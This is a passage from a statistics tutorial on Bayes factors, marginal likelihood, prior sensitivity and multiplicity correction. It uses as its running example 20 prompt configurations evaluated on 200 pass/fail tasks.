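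In the 10-task example, the flexible statistical model gives the first task a 50% chance of success, because it has no data yet. After 8 successes in 10 tasks, it gives the next task a 75% chance, while the rigid one still gives it 60%. If the true score is 80%, the flexible statistical model will make better predictions from then on. It still has the lower marginal likelihood, because that measure includes the poor predictions it made when it had little data. Lotfi and colleagues suggest a *conditional* marginal likelihood, which leaves out the early predictions and so comes closer to measuring performance on new data.

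The ordinary marginal likelihood is therefore better for judging whether configurations differ than for predicting how well a chosen configuration will do next month.

### Which hypotheses to compare

A Bayes factor compares two explanations of the same data. Each of 20 configurations produces its own data, so treating them as competing models and picking the one with the highest marginal likelihood would be a mistake. If every true score is 60%, a configuration that solves 120 of 200 tasks has produced a result about 14 times as probable as the top scorer's 136. Ranking configurations by the probability of their results would therefore put ordinary ones above the highest-scoring one.

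The Occam penalty also has no effect on a configuration, because a prompt has no parameters that adapt to the tasks during the test.

The marginal likelihood becomes useful once the competing explanations are hypotheses about the whole score table. Three of them matter most here:

| Hypothesis | Assumption about the 20 true scores | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| All equal | Every true score is 60% | Nothing |
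| All different | True scores follow a normal distribution around 60% with a given spread | All 20 true scores |
| One stands apart | 19 true scores are 60% and one is something else | Which one, and its true score |

The configurations could also form two groups, or three, and so on, with those in each group equally good. *Flexible Bayesian Multiple Comparison Adjustment Using Dirichlet Process and Beta-Binomial Model Priors* (2022) represents each such hypothesis as a way of dividing the configurations into groups that share a value. Twenty configurations can be divided in about 52 trillion ways.

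The calculation for the configuration named in advance tests whether that particular configuration stands apart from the rest. If the evaluator instead picks a configuration because it scored highest, the marginal likelihood has to average over all 20 configurations that could have been the exception, so the number tried affects the result.

*Bayes Factors for Mixed Models* (van Doorn, Aust and colleagues, 2023) discusses seven expert commentaries on *mixed models*, which combine effects common to all the data with effects that vary between groups. The experts often disagreed strongly about the best way to set up comparisons between these models. An evaluator who reports a Bayes factor should therefore also report the two hypotheses it compares.

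### Testing the 20 configurations for real differences

In the running example, the simplest comparison is between "all true scores are 60%" and "the true scores follow a normal distribution around 60% with a standard deviation of 2 points". With standard error s and true spread t, the measured scores have variance s² under the hypothesis of equality and s² + t² under the hypothesis of differences. Both hypotheses have exact marginal likelihoods. If d is a configuration's distance from the 60% average and K is the number of configurations, then

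log Bayes factor = −(K/2) × ln((s² + t²) / s²) + ½ × (sum of d²) × (1/s² − 1/(s² + t²)).

With s² = 12 and t² = 4, the total variance is 16. The 20 scores have a standard deviation of 4.0 points, so the sum of d² is 20 × 16 = 320. The two terms are

- penalty: −10 × ln(16/12) = −2.88
- better fit: ½ × 320 × (1/12 − 1/16) = +3.33

and they sum to 0.46 before rounding. The Bayes factor is e^0.46, or about 1.6, in favor of real differences. If the two hypotheses were equally probable beforehand, the probability that the configurations differ rises only from 50% to 61%.

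The penalty of 2.88 comes from MacKay's ratio of widths. Under the hypothesis of differences, each true score has a standard deviation of 2 points before the test and 1.73 points after 200 tasks. The ratio is 0.866, and its 20th power is 0.056, which has a natural logarithm of −2.88. The hypothesis of differences therefore fits the table 28 times better, but the penalty divides that advantage by about 18.

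Rougier and Priebe's exact formula divides the same total differently. The most probable true scores lie a quarter of the way from 60% to the measured scores, and they improve the log likelihood by 5.83. The flexibility term is 5.38, which includes the 2.88 for the narrowing and 2.50 for moving the true scores away from the center of the prior. The difference is again 0.46, so the choice of fit changes the apparent size of the penalty but not the Bayes factor.

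The evidence is this weak even though the best score is 8 points above average, because one of 20 noisy scores will often be far from the average. The best score contributes 0.52 to the log Bayes factor, while the other 19 together contribute −0.07, which slightly favors equality. The 2-point spread fits this table best, so any other fixed spread would give a smaller Bayes factor.

A Bayes factor of 1.6 isn't good evidence for equality either. With 20 configurations and 200 tasks each, the comparison has little chance of showing whether the configurations differ. A typical result is 1.6 if the true spread is 2 points and 0.7 if all the configurations are equal. With 800 tasks each, the typical Bayes factor would be about 130 in favor of differences if the spread is 2 points, and about 16 in favor of equality if the configurations are equal.

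These figures assume that the configurations' noise is independent. If the configurations shared a task set and their noise had a correlation of 0.5, only 2.45 points of noise would be specific to each configuration. Scores with a standard deviation of 4.0 points would then be much harder to explain by chance, and the Bayes factor would be in the hundreds. An evaluator therefore needs the results for each task before drawing a conclusion from the 20 averages.

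Kass and Raftery applied the same kind of test to Vinnie Johnson, a basketball player with a reputation for hot and cold streaks, to see whether his chance of making a shot varied from game to game. His games correspond to configurations and his shots to tasks. Over 380 games, the data favored a constant chance by about 6 to 1 over one that varied with a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points, and by about 59 to 1 over one with a standard deviation of 4.9 points. The data could not rule out smaller variation. With this many games, the test could provide substantial evidence that the chances were nearly equal, which it cannot do with the 20 configurations.

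### Hypotheses written after seeing the scores

The Occam penalty does not protect against a hypothesis that someone fitted to the data before the calculation. Suppose an evaluator looks at the table and proposes that the 20 true scores exactly equal the 20 measured scores. This hypothesis has no free parameters, so its penalty is zero. Its log Bayes factor against equality is 320 / (2 × 12) = 13.3, which is more than 600,000 to 1.

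MacKay discusses an extreme version, the "Sure Thing" hypothesis, which he credits to the physicist E. T. Jaynes. It holds that the data had to be exactly what they were. MacKay answers that it belongs to an immense class of similar hypotheses, one for each possible data set, and that each deserves a tiny prior probability. The marginal likelihood strongly favors the Sure Thing, so only the prior can count against it.

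Lotfi and colleagues show that maximizing the marginal likelihood can lead to overfitting in practice. They used a small neural network as part of a prior and trained it to maximize the marginal likelihood. The resulting model fitted the training data closely but made poor and overconfident predictions elsewhere. They warn that appeals to Occam's razor can make it seem safe to keep widening the search for a better model. An evaluator who tries many statistical models and reports the one with the highest marginal likelihood can overfit in the same way as one who tries many prompts.

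### Computing the marginal likelihood

The exact formula above works because both distributions are normal with known variances. Some harder problems also have closed forms. For example, *Bayes Factor Consistency for One-way Random Effects Model* (2013) gives one for comparing groups when the variances are unknown, using a particular prior on their ratio. Most realistic analyses, however, need an approximation.

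A grid works well when there is only one unknown. If the true spread is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 5 points, averaging the exact Bayes factor over a fine grid of spreads gives 0.99, which is no evidence either way. With many unknowns, the grid becomes too large. In principle, we can instead average the likelihood over random draws from the prior, but Kass and Raftery point out that most draws fit the data badly, so a few good ones dominate the average. Murray and Ghahramani used 100 million draws for a problem with at most three parameters.

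**Laplace's approximation** replaces likelihood times prior with a normal curve that has the same height and curvature at the peak, because the area under a normal curve is easy to calculate. Kass and Raftery consider fewer than 5 observations per parameter worrying and more than 20 usually enough. The method can still fail with plenty of data if there are several peaks, because the normal curve matches only one of them.

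Testing for differences between configurations creates another problem. A spread cannot be negative, so the hypothesis of equality, a spread of zero, is at the edge of the permitted range. Saville and Herring (2009), in *Testing Random Effects in the Linear Mixed Model Using Approximate Bayes Factors*, note that this causes problems for approximate Bayes factors. In the running example, with the spread uniform from 0 to 5 points, the error is small. Laplace's approximation gives 1.00 instead of 0.99. But if the 20 scores had a standard deviation of 3.0 points, the peak would be at a spread of zero, and half of the normal curve would cover negative spreads. The approximation would then give 0.78 instead of the correct 0.36.

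Fixing the spread at its best estimate can be worse, because that estimate may be zero. *To Vary or Not To Vary* (2025) computes the Bayes factor for equality by dividing the posterior density at "no differences" by the prior density there. A prior with zero spread has infinite density at that point, so the Bayes factor becomes zero, which implies complete support for differences even though the estimated spread is zero. The paper therefore requires an estimate strictly above zero.

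The **Bayesian information criterion** (BIC) is simpler still. It approximates the log marginal likelihood by the log best-fit likelihood minus (k/2) × ln n, where k is the number of parameters and n the number of observations. It needs no explicit prior, but according to Kass and Raftery it behaves roughly as if the prior contained as much information as one observation. A single pass/fail task has a standard deviation of 49 points, so for the 20 configurations this amounts to a prior in which true scores also have a standard deviation of 49 points.

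With 20 parameters and 200 tasks each, the penalty brings the log Bayes factor to 13.3 − 10 × ln 200 = −39.6, or odds of more than 10^17 to 1 in favor of equality. If the evaluator instead counts the spread as the only parameter and the 20 configurations as the observations, the odds for equality are less than 3 to 1. Kass and Raftery warn that the right count is subtle in *hierarchical models*, which treat the true scores as draws from a common distribution. Rougier and Priebe advise estimating the marginal likelihood directly instead.

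**Bridge sampling** is a common way to do that. As *A Tutorial on Bridge Sampling* (2017) explains, the method uses random draws from the posterior and from a simpler *proposal* distribution, typically a normal distribution fitted to the posterior. For each draw, the software divides the product of the likelihood and the prior by the proposal's density. If the proposal matched the posterior perfectly, this ratio would equal the marginal likelihood everywhere. Because the match is never perfect, bridge sampling combines the ratios from both sets of draws, starting from a guess at the marginal likelihood and updating it until it stops changing noticeably.

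The method fails when the two distributions overlap too little, because a few draws then dominate the result. Micaletto and Vehtari (2025), in *Bridge Sampling Diagnostics*, tested a formula for the standard error of the log marginal likelihood. When the formula gave less than 0.3, 95% intervals contained the reference value 93% to 98% of the time. When it gave about 1, they contained it only 18% to 44% of the time. The formula cannot exceed about 1.05, however bad the estimate is. For one statistical model with 933 parameters, it gave about 1.0, but the standard deviation across repeated runs was 4.8, which corresponds to a factor of about 120 in the marginal likelihood.

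Even an error of 0.3 is too large for the 20 configurations. If two log marginal likelihoods have independent errors of that size, the log Bayes factor has an error of 0.42, almost as large as its value of 0.46. *bridgesampling* (2017), which introduces a software package for the method, recommends repeating the computation to see how much the Bayes factor varies. Repetition doesn't reveal a bias that affects every run, so *Workflow Techniques for the Robust Use of Bayes Factors* (2021) also calls for checks that the estimates match the true Bayes factor. The running example can serve as such a check because its exact answer is known.

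## How the penalty depends on the prior and on the statistical models compared

The Bayes factor of 1.6 in favor of real differences between the 20 configurations depends on the evaluator's assumption that, if the configurations differ, their true scores have a standard deviation of 2 points. With a wider assumed spread, the same 20 scores become strong evidence that all the configurations are equal.

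### Wider priors on the same scores

The following table shows the test results for four values of the spread. The penalty and the improvement in fit come from the exact formula used before, and they add up to the log Bayes factor.

| Spread assumed if configurations differ | Penalty | Better fit | Bayes factor for differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | −2.88 | +3.33 | 1.6 |
| 5 points | −11.26 | +9.01 | 0.11 |
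| 10 points | −22.34 | +11.90 | 0.00003 |
| 50 points | −53.44 | +13.27 | 4 × 10^−18 |

If the true spread were 5 points, the measured scores should have a standard deviation of 6.1 points, and it would be 4.0 points or less only about 1% of the time. If the configurations had equal true scores, the standard deviation would be 4.0 points or more about 14% of the time, so equality is the better of the two explanations.

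A spread of 50 points implies far larger differences. The best of 20 configurations would typically score about 94 points above the group's 60% average, or more than 150%, and about a third of the true scores would lie below 0% or above 100%. Few evaluators would choose such a prior deliberately, but the Bayesian information criterion implies a similar one, with a spread of 49 points.

The improvement in fit is largest when every true score equals its measured score. That maximum is 13.33, but the penalty can grow without limit. Once the spread is much larger than the noise, doubling the spread halves the prior density near each of the 20 true scores, which divides the Bayes factor by 2^20, or about a million.

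### The Lindley–Bartlett paradox

The same effect appears with a single configuration. Suppose the evaluator chooses one in advance and it scores 68%, which is 2.3 standard errors above 60%. If its true score were 60%, a result at least this far from 60% in either direction would occur only 2% of the time. This probability is the *p-value*, and many researchers treat a value below 5% as evidence of a difference. With a normal prior for the true score centered on 60%, the Bayes factor in favor of a difference is 3.5 if the prior's standard deviation is 10 points and 1.0 if it is 50 points. The Bayes factor falls towards zero as the prior widens further.

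Cousins (2013), in *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics*, gives a formula for this case. If the prior's standard deviation τ is much larger than the standard error s, and the score lies z standard errors from the value being tested, then

Bayes factor for equality ≈ (τ / s) × e^(−z²/2).

Evidence for equality therefore grows in proportion to the width of the prior. It also grows with the number of tasks if z stays the same, because more tasks make s smaller. In 1957 the statistician Dennis Lindley drew attention to the effect of sample size. According to Cousins, Maurice Bartlett soon replied that Lindley had left out the width of the prior, and that the result was much more arbitrary because it depended on that width.

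*On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* (Robert, 2013) gives an example in which the two hypotheses start out equally probable and the prior is as wide as the standard deviation of one observation. With 16,818 observations, a result 1.96 standard errors from the tested value has a p-value of 5%, yet the posterior probability that the tested value is exactly right is 95%. For pass/fail tasks with a true score near 60%, the prior would have a standard deviation of 49 points and the result would be 0.74 points above the tested value.

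Robert argues that this is not really a paradox, because in practice z doesn't stay fixed as tasks accumulate. If the configuration is truly better, z keeps growing and the Bayes factor eventually favors a difference. Robert also considers it reasonable to reject an alternative so vague that it puts almost no probability near any particular value. Both arguments are sound, but the result can still mislead. A true score of exactly 60% explains a lead of 0.74 points better than an alternative that allows almost any score, but not better than a true score of 60.5% or 61%, which is probably what someone asking whether the prompt matters has in mind.

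Collecting more data does not remove the influence of the prior's width. *Marginal likelihood computation for model selection and hypothesis testing* (2020) contrasts this with ordinary estimation, where strong data make the posterior nearly independent of the prior. Cousins quotes the statistician Robert Kass, who describes Bayes factors as "contaminated by a constant that does not go away asymptotically".

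Cousins argues that in physics an exact value can stand in for a narrow range, as long as the range is much smaller than the measurement error. The same applies to the 20 configurations, which answers the objection to the test that two differently worded prompts never have exactly the same true score. A spread of 0.5 points has a Bayes factor of only 1.07 against exact equality, so "equal" here means equal to within about half a point.

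### Priors with no finite total

An evaluator might try to avoid choosing a width by treating every spread from zero upwards as equally plausible. This is an *improper prior*, meaning that its total probability is infinite. It has the form c × h(t), where h(t) is the shape of the prior and c is an arbitrary constant, because no value of c makes the total equal one. Martino and Llorente (2026), in *A note on the area under the likelihood and the fake evidence*, explain that this is often harmless in estimation because c appears in both the numerator and the denominator of Bayes' rule and cancels. However, c does not cancel in a marginal likelihood.

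In the running example, setting the prior density to 1 for every spread gives a Bayes factor of 5.0 in favor of differences if the evaluator measures the spread in percentage points. If the evaluator writes the same scores as fractions, so that 2 points becomes 0.02, the Bayes factor is 0.05, or 20 to 1 in favor of equality. *Bayesian hypothesis tests with diffuse priors* (2017) points out that analysts can make the Bayes factor favor either hypothesis by changing constants like this density.

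A very wide proper prior is no substitute, since Martino and Llorente show that the marginal likelihood shrinks to zero as the prior widens. The constant does cancel when both hypotheses share a parameter and give it the same improper prior. For example, if the average of the 20 true scores were unknown, it would be a parameter whether or not the configurations differed. Robert finds this convenient but sees no mathematical or statistical justification for assuming that the two constants are the same. Even if they are, the constant doesn't cancel for the spread, which is a parameter only if the configurations differ.

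### Choosing the width to get a verdict

A vague prior can make it look as if the evaluation setup doesn't matter when it clearly does. Suppose the 20 scores had a standard deviation of 6.0 points instead of 4.0. Noise alone would produce that much variation about 7 times in a million. The Bayes factor favors differences by about 8,000 to 1 if the assumed spread is 5 points, but it favors equality by about 17 billion to 1 if the assumed spread is 50 points.

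A developer who wanted to argue that one published score is enough could therefore get overwhelming support by choosing a 50-point prior and calling it uninformative. Llorente, Martino and colleagues (2022) warn about this use of "uninformative" in *On the safe use of prior densities for Bayesian model selection*. A wide prior has little influence on an estimate but a large influence on a comparison of hypotheses.

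Evaluators can also bias the result by choosing the prior's width after they see the scores. In the running example, an evaluator who expected a spread of 5 points would find odds of more than 9 to 1 against differences. If they then switched to 2 points because that spread fits the scores best, they would find slight evidence for differences.

No other spread gives a Bayes factor above 1.6 here, so the possible gain is limited. The limits are much wider when the form of the prior is unrestricted. Llorente and colleagues show that the choice of prior can place the marginal likelihood anywhere between the lowest and the highest value of the likelihood, and the highest belongs to the hypothesis that copies the measured scores. Evaluators can rule out such adjustment of the prior by publishing it before they run the configurations.

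### Where a defensible width can come from

Cousins concludes that the width of the prior is fundamentally personal and subjective, and that attempts to derive a standard value have not produced agreement. Some ways of choosing a width are still better than others.

*Earlier evaluations* are the most direct source for the prior. An evaluator who has tested many prompts on similar tasks can estimate their true spread, after subtracting noise, and use it for the next set. But the spread varies with the kind of configuration. Dan and colleagues found gaps of 0.9 to 7.5 points between three scaffolds, which correspond to standard deviations of roughly 0.5 to 4.4 points before subtracting noise. In the running example, the Bayes factor would be 1.1 with the smaller standard deviation and 0.25 with the larger. Past results from rewording prompts are also a poor guide to the effect of giving the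 system web search.

Formal rules for choosing the prior width don't require a history. Many set the width to the standard deviation of a single observation, which for pass/fail tasks is again 49 points. Cousins finds it puzzling to praise the penalty as a central feature of Bayesian reasoning and then set its size from the properties of the measuring instrument. Bartlett suggested a width inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so that the Bayes factor would not depend on the number of observations. But then an evaluator's expectations about prompts would depend on how many tasks the test contained.

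*A prior on the spread itself* is less fragile because it does not commit the evaluator to one value. The next table shows how the running example changes when the upper limit on the spread rises from 5 points to 50.

| How the evaluator treats the spread | Bayes factor, limit of 5 points | Bayes factor, limit of 50 points |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at the limit | 0.11 | 4 × 10^−18 |
| Equally likely anywhere from 0 to the limit | 0.99 | 0.10 |
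| Each doubling equally likely, from 0.5 points to the limit | 1.1 | 0.58 |

With a uniform prior on the spread, raising the upper limit tenfold increases the penalty by a factor of about 10. The penalty grows so much less because the evaluator is vague about one number instead of 20 separate true scores. Giving every doubling of the spread the same prior probability reduces the penalty further. *Objective Bayesian approach to the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox* (2020) applies a prior of this kind to the size of a single effect. The Bayes factor then stays constant as data accumulate, until the data favor a value near or beyond the edge of the prior's range. When used on the spread, such a prior needs a lower limit above zero. If that limit is tiny, much of the probability goes to spreads that nobody could distinguish from zero, and the Bayes factor moves towards 1 whatever the scores are.

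*A sensitivity range* shows readers how much the choice of prior matters. In the running example, the Bayes factor falls from 1.6 to 0.11 as the fixed spread rises from 1 to 5 points, so anyone who finds all those spreads plausible should not draw a firm conclusion. The range of priors is also a choice, and a wide enough range makes almost any result look inconclusive. For a set of prompts, the most defensible approach seems to be to use a prior on the spread with an upper limit taken from earlier evaluations, publish that prior in advance, and report a sensitivity range with it.

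### Explaining the scores and predicting new ones

Lotfi and colleagues think the marginal likelihood ought to change when the prior does, because it measures how probable the data were under the prior. They criticize using it to choose the statistical model that will predict best, since a poor prior can still lead to a good posterior.

Their simplest example estimates the mean of a normal distribution. Once the prior on the mean was moderately wide, widening it further left the predictions for new data unchanged but kept lowering the marginal likelihood. A narrow prior centered on the wrong value could have a higher marginal likelihood than a very wide one, even though it led to worse predictions.

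In a second experiment, they generated 100 noisy points from a sum of waves at nine frequencies and compared a statistical model that allowed all nine with one that allowed only three. The log marginal likelihood was 53.8 for the three-frequency model and 28.9 for the nine-frequency model. That is a Bayes factor of more than 10 billion to 1 in favor of the three-frequency model, even though it could not reproduce the true curve. The nine-frequency model predicted better once it had about 50 points, but the marginal likelihood favored the simpler model until there were 297 points.

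The cause was the prior, which gave all nine frequencies equally wide ranges although the high-frequency waves in the data were small. When the researchers narrowed the prior at high frequencies to match, the nine-frequency model's predictions barely changed, but its marginal likelihood rose to about the level of the simpler model's. A low marginal likelihood can therefore be a reason to reconsider the prior and keep the rest of the statistical model.

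Lotfi and colleagues also compared 25 neural networks for classifying images. Networks with higher marginal likelihoods tended to be more accurate on new images with a narrow prior on the parameters but less accurate with wide priors, even though the width of the prior hardly affected accuracy. This evidence is weaker than that from the wave experiment, where the researchers could calculate the marginal likelihood exactly. Here they had to use Laplace's approximation, which exaggerates the penalty for large networks.

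Their partial remedy, the conditional marginal likelihood, leaves out the predictions for the first m − 1 observations:

conditional log marginal likelihood = sum of log p(observation i | all earlier observations), for i from m to n.

The result depends on the order of the observations, so they recommend averaging over several random orders. In the network comparison, the conditional version correlated positively with accuracy under both narrow and wide priors, except among the largest networks, whose confidence predicted their accuracy poorly.

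For the 20 configurations, the evaluator could use 100 tasks to update the prior and the other 100 for the comparison. Suppose the scores on the first 100 tasks had a standard deviation of 5.3 points, which is typical if the true spread is 2 points. For assumed spreads of 2, 5 and 50 points, the conditional Bayes factors are then 1.4, 0.34 and 0.006, compared with ordinary Bayes factors of 1.6, 0.11 and 4 × 10^−18. Widening the prior without limit would lower the conditional Bayes factor only to 0.005. That value still strongly favors equality, because 100 tasks per configuration are too few to fully correct a very vague prior.

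Kirsch (2023), in *Bayesian Model Selection*, replies that the conditional version can also favor the statistical model that predicts worse. Kirsch distinguishes two causes of poor predictions. In *prior-data conflict*, the prior favors the wrong parameter values, but this matters less as data accumulate. In *misspecification*, no parameter values match the real process, and more data cannot fix that. A statistical model with a good prior and the wrong structure may therefore predict well at first and poorly later. Because the conditional marginal likelihood adds up predictions made along the way, the good early ones can raise that model's score. Lotfi and colleagues themselves add that the conditional version does not prevent overfitting when people use it to choose among many statistical models, since the choice is still fitted to the held-out observations.

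*Bayesian Model Selection with an Application to Cosmology* (Gigiberia, 2025) reports a similar result for three theories of dark energy, fitted to data from 1,829 exploding stars. All three predicted about equally well, but the Bayes factors favored one of them over a simpler theory and a more flexible one. The more flexible theory had an additional parameter, to which Gigiberia gave a wide prior. Such a prior can lower a theory's marginal likelihood without making its predictions noticeably worse.

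### When no statistical model is right

With even prior odds, the Bayes factor of 1.6 gave a 61% probability that the configurations differ. That figure assumes that one of the two hypotheses is correct, including its model of the noise. If both model the noise wrongly, more data can make the wrong answer look certain.

Suppose all configurations are equally good, but the tasks come in groups that a configuration tends to pass or fail together. The real standard error might then be 5 points, while an evaluator who ignores the grouping uses 3.46. Twenty scores would typically have a standard deviation of 5 points. The Bayes factor for a spread of 2 points would then favor real differences between configurations by 10 to 1, and with 100 configurations by more than 100,000 to 1. Neither hypothesis includes the additional noise, so it counts as evidence that the configurations differ.

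Ignoring the correlation between configurations tested on the same tasks can cause the opposite error. If the true spread is 2 points and the correlation is 0.5, the scores typically have a standard deviation of 3.2 points. For 100 configurations, an analysis that treats the noise as independent would then favor equality by about 50 to 1, while the correct analysis would favor differences by about 2,400 to 1. In both cases, a plot of the results by task and task group would be more useful than a more precise Bayes factor.

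A smaller example shows how unstable posterior probabilities become when every hypothesis is wrong. Suppose a configuration's true score is 70%, but the evaluator considers only two hypotheses, 60% and 80%, and gives them equal prior probability. On 200 tasks, the configuration should solve about 140, with a standard deviation of 6.5. The next table shows the results for 134, 140 and 146 tasks solved.

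| Tasks solved | Posterior probability of 80% | Average over resampled data | Stacking weight on 80% | Stacked prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 134 | 0.07% | 14% | 35% | 67% |
| 140 | 21% | 42% | 50% | 70% |
| 146 | 99% | 76% | 65% | 73% |

Ordinary luck can move the evaluator from near certainty in one wrong hypothesis to near certainty in the other. With more tasks the swings are larger, because the number of successes varies more and each additional success multiplies the odds by 2.7.

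The third column shows the results of *BayesBag*, a method that repeatedly resamples the observed tasks with replacement, computes the posterior probabilities for each sample and averages them. A commenter on the blog post *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2024) recommends it for this problem and cites two papers on it by Jonathan Huggins and Jeffrey Miller. The averages are less extreme because they reflect how easily a different sample of tasks would have changed the answer, but they still divide the probability between two wrong hypotheses.

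### Comparing and combining predictions

Predictive comparison doesn't require any candidate to be true. The evaluator leaves out one task, fits each statistical model to the others and records the log of the probability that model gives to the omitted result. The sum of these logs over all tasks is the statistical model's predictive score. The prior's width matters much less than in a Bayes factor, because each prediction uses nearly all the data.

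*Stacking* uses these predictions to combine the statistical models. If p_k(i) is the probability that statistical model k gives to the result on task i after being fitted to the other tasks, stacking chooses the weights w_k that maximize

sum over tasks of log(w_1 × p_1(i) + w_2 × p_2(i) + …),

where the weights cannot be negative and must add up to one. In the example with 140 tasks solved, it puts half the weight on each hypothesis, because the mixture then predicts a 70% success rate. Neither hypothesis allows that rate, but it is the correct one. When luck changes the number solved by six, the prediction moves by only 3 points.

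A stacking weight is not the probability that a hypothesis is true, so we cannot use stacking to determine whether the configurations differ. Stacking also distinguishes poorly between statistical models that make similar predictions. In the running example, the hypothesis of equality predicts a 60% success rate on new tasks for the top configuration, and the hypothesis with a 2-point spread predicts 62%. Rougier and Priebe observe that the best statistical model for understanding a system need not be the best for prediction.

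The evaluator must also decide which scores to leave out. If the configurations share tasks, leaving out a single cell of the score table makes prediction too easy, because the other configurations' results show how hard that task is. Leaving out a whole row tests predictions for a new task, while leaving out a whole column tests predictions for an untested configuration. A statistical model that does well on one of these tests may do badly on the other.

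## Correcting for how many configurations were tried

If the evaluator had tried 200 configurations instead of 20 and the best had still scored 68%, luck would be enough to explain the result, because the best of 200 equally good configurations should score about 69.5%. The more configurations an evaluator tries, the more evidence they need before concluding that the top-scoring one is better than the others.

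The Occam penalty depends on how widely a hypothesis spreads its predictions, so it doesn't correct for how many hypotheses the evaluator looked at. That requires a *multiplicity correction*, which in Bayesian statistics comes from the prior probabilities of the hypotheses.

### The same Bayes factor for 1 configuration or 200

Take the top configuration alone and compare two statistical models of its score. The first fixes its true score at 60%. The second lets the true score differ from 60%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The measured score then has a variance of 12 under the first and 12 + 25 = 37 under the second, so for a lead of 8 points

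Bayes factor = √(12/37) × e^(½ × 8² × (1/12 − 1/37)) = 3.5.

The calculation uses only the configuration's score, the average, the noise and the width of the prior, so the result doesn't depend on whether 20 configurations were tried or 200. Changing the width can't raise the Bayes factor much, because no normal prior centered on 60% gives one above 3.8.

In regression, an analyst may want to know which of many candidate variables help to predict an outcome. Scott and Berger (2010), in *Bayes and Empirical-Bayes Multiplicity Adjustment in the Variable-Selection Problem*, point out that the Bayes factor between two fixed statistical models stays the same when the analyst adds more candidate variables, so it cannot limit the number of false discoveries. They trace the remedy to the statistician Harold Jeffreys, who in 1939 suggested ways of dividing prior probability among hypotheses and called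 this "correcting for selection".

### Dividing the prior among the candidates

The simplest division assumes that at most one configuration differs from the rest. Chang and Berger (2016), in *Comparison of Bayesian and Frequentist Multiplicity Correction For Testing Mutually Exclusive Hypotheses*, study this case. They give some prior probability to "none differs" and split the remainder equally among the claims that one particular candidate does. If "none differs" gets one half, each of K configurations gets 1/(2K), and

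odds for one configuration against "none differs" = Bayes factor / K.

| Configurations tried | Prior probability of each claim | Odds for the 68% configuration | Score needed for even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 3.5 | 64.5% |
| 5 | 10% | 0.69 | 68.8% |
| 20 | 2.5% | 0.17 | 71.2% |
| 200 | 0.25% | 0.017 | 74.4% |

With 20 configurations, it is about six times as probable that none differs as that the top-scoring one does. The score needed for even odds rises slowly as the number of configurations grows, because each additional point of lead multiplies the Bayes factor by more than the previous point did.

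To get the probability of every claim, we also need the other 19 scores. If they are roughly normally distributed, the top configuration has an 8% probability of being the exception, and the probability that none differs is 48%, barely changed from its prior value of 50%. Chang and Berger prove that if no candidate differs, the probability of "none differs" returns to its prior value as the number of candidates grows, however strongly their noise is correlated. A long search of this kind can therefore fail to find a better configuration without showing that none exists.

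The number of configurations tried also affects the marginal likelihood of the hypothesis that one unknown configuration differs from the rest, but only because, under that hypothesis, each of the 20 has a prior probability of 1/20 of being the exception. The correction comes from the prior whether the evaluator treats the 20 claims separately or together.

This correction is strict. Suppose the evaluator declares a winner only if its probability exceeds 50%. With 20 equally good configurations and 200 tasks each, a false winner would appear less than 1% of the time. But a configuration that was truly 8 points better than the others would pass only about one time in nine. With 800 tasks each, it would pass more than 90% of the time. Chang and Berger find that the rate of false winners keeps falling as candidates are added, which they consider much too strict by ordinary statistical standards.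 They attribute this to the assumption that the analyst knows how large a real difference would be. When they estimated that size from the data, the rate fell far more slowly.

Adding tasks is an efficient way to compensate for trying more configurations. In Chang and Berger's analysis, the method settles on the right answer as long as the amount of data per candidate grows faster than the logarithm of the number of candidates. If the 8-point lead held up over 800 tasks, the Bayes factor would be about 4,500, and dividing it by 20 would still leave odds of more than 200 to 1.

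The division by K also stays the same when configurations share tasks, because the resulting correlation changes the Bayes factor, not the prior. The Bonferroni correction, the usual non-Bayesian method, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, which can be far too severe when the tests are correlated. If the 20 configurations' noise had a correlation of 0.5, the Bayes factor for the top configuration would be about 39. Compared with "none differs", its odds would be about 2 to 1 in favor instead of 6 to 1 against.

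### Equal probability for every subset gives no correction

Several configurations may differ from 60%. With 20 configurations, there are 2^20, or about a million, possible subsets of configurations that differ. An evaluator who wants to be neutral might give every subset the same prior probability.

That choice removes the correction. Giving every subset equal probability means each configuration has a 50% prior probability of differing, independently of the others. When the noise is also independent, the top configuration's posterior odds equal its Bayes factor of 3.5, a probability of 78%, whether 20 or 200 configurations were tried. If all configurations were equally good, about a fifth would still have a posterior probability above 50%, giving about 4 false discoveries out of 20 or 39 out of 200.

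The prior is also less neutral than it looks, because it implies that about half the configurations differ. The more configurations there are, the more tightly it concentrates around that proportion. With 200 configurations, the expected number that differ is 100, with a standard deviation of about 7. The prior probability that none differs is one in 2^200.

### Learning the fraction of real differences

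Scott and Berger recommend treating the fraction of candidates with a real effect as unknown. If every fraction from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, every *number* of real effects from 0 to K is also equally likely, and the subsets of each size share that size's probability equally:

prior probability of one particular subset of size k = 1 / ((K + 1) × number of subsets of size k).

There is only one way for no configuration to differ, but there are K ways for exactly one to differ. The prior odds against one particular configuration differing, rather than none, are therefore K to 1. In Scott and Berger's example, the prior odds against adding the first variable are 30 to 1 with 30 candidates and 60 to 1 with 60. The odds against later additions are lower. If k variables are already in the model, the odds against adding the next one are (K − k)/(k + 1) to 1, so for the tenth variable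 they are 2.1 to 1 with 30 candidates and 5.1 to 1 with 60. Once more than half the variables are in, the prior favors adding another.

This makes sense because the other configurations provide evidence about each one. If one of 20 configurations has a moderate lead and 15 of the others clearly differ from the average, it probably does too, but if the other 19 all look like noise, its lead is probably noise as well.

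The running example shows how much the choice of prior matters. The calculations again assume that the other 19 scores are roughly normally distributed and that noise is independent across configurations.

| Prior over the hypotheses | Prior probability that the top configuration differs | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|
| Every subset equally likely | 50% | 78% |
| Every fraction equally likely | 50% | 57% |
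| At most one differs, with half the probability on "none" | 2.5% | 8% |

The correction in the second row is mild because 20 noisy scores provide little evidence about the fraction. A larger search provides more evidence. If the same 68% score came from one of 200 configurations and the others varied only by chance, that configuration's probability of differing would fall to roughly 15%.

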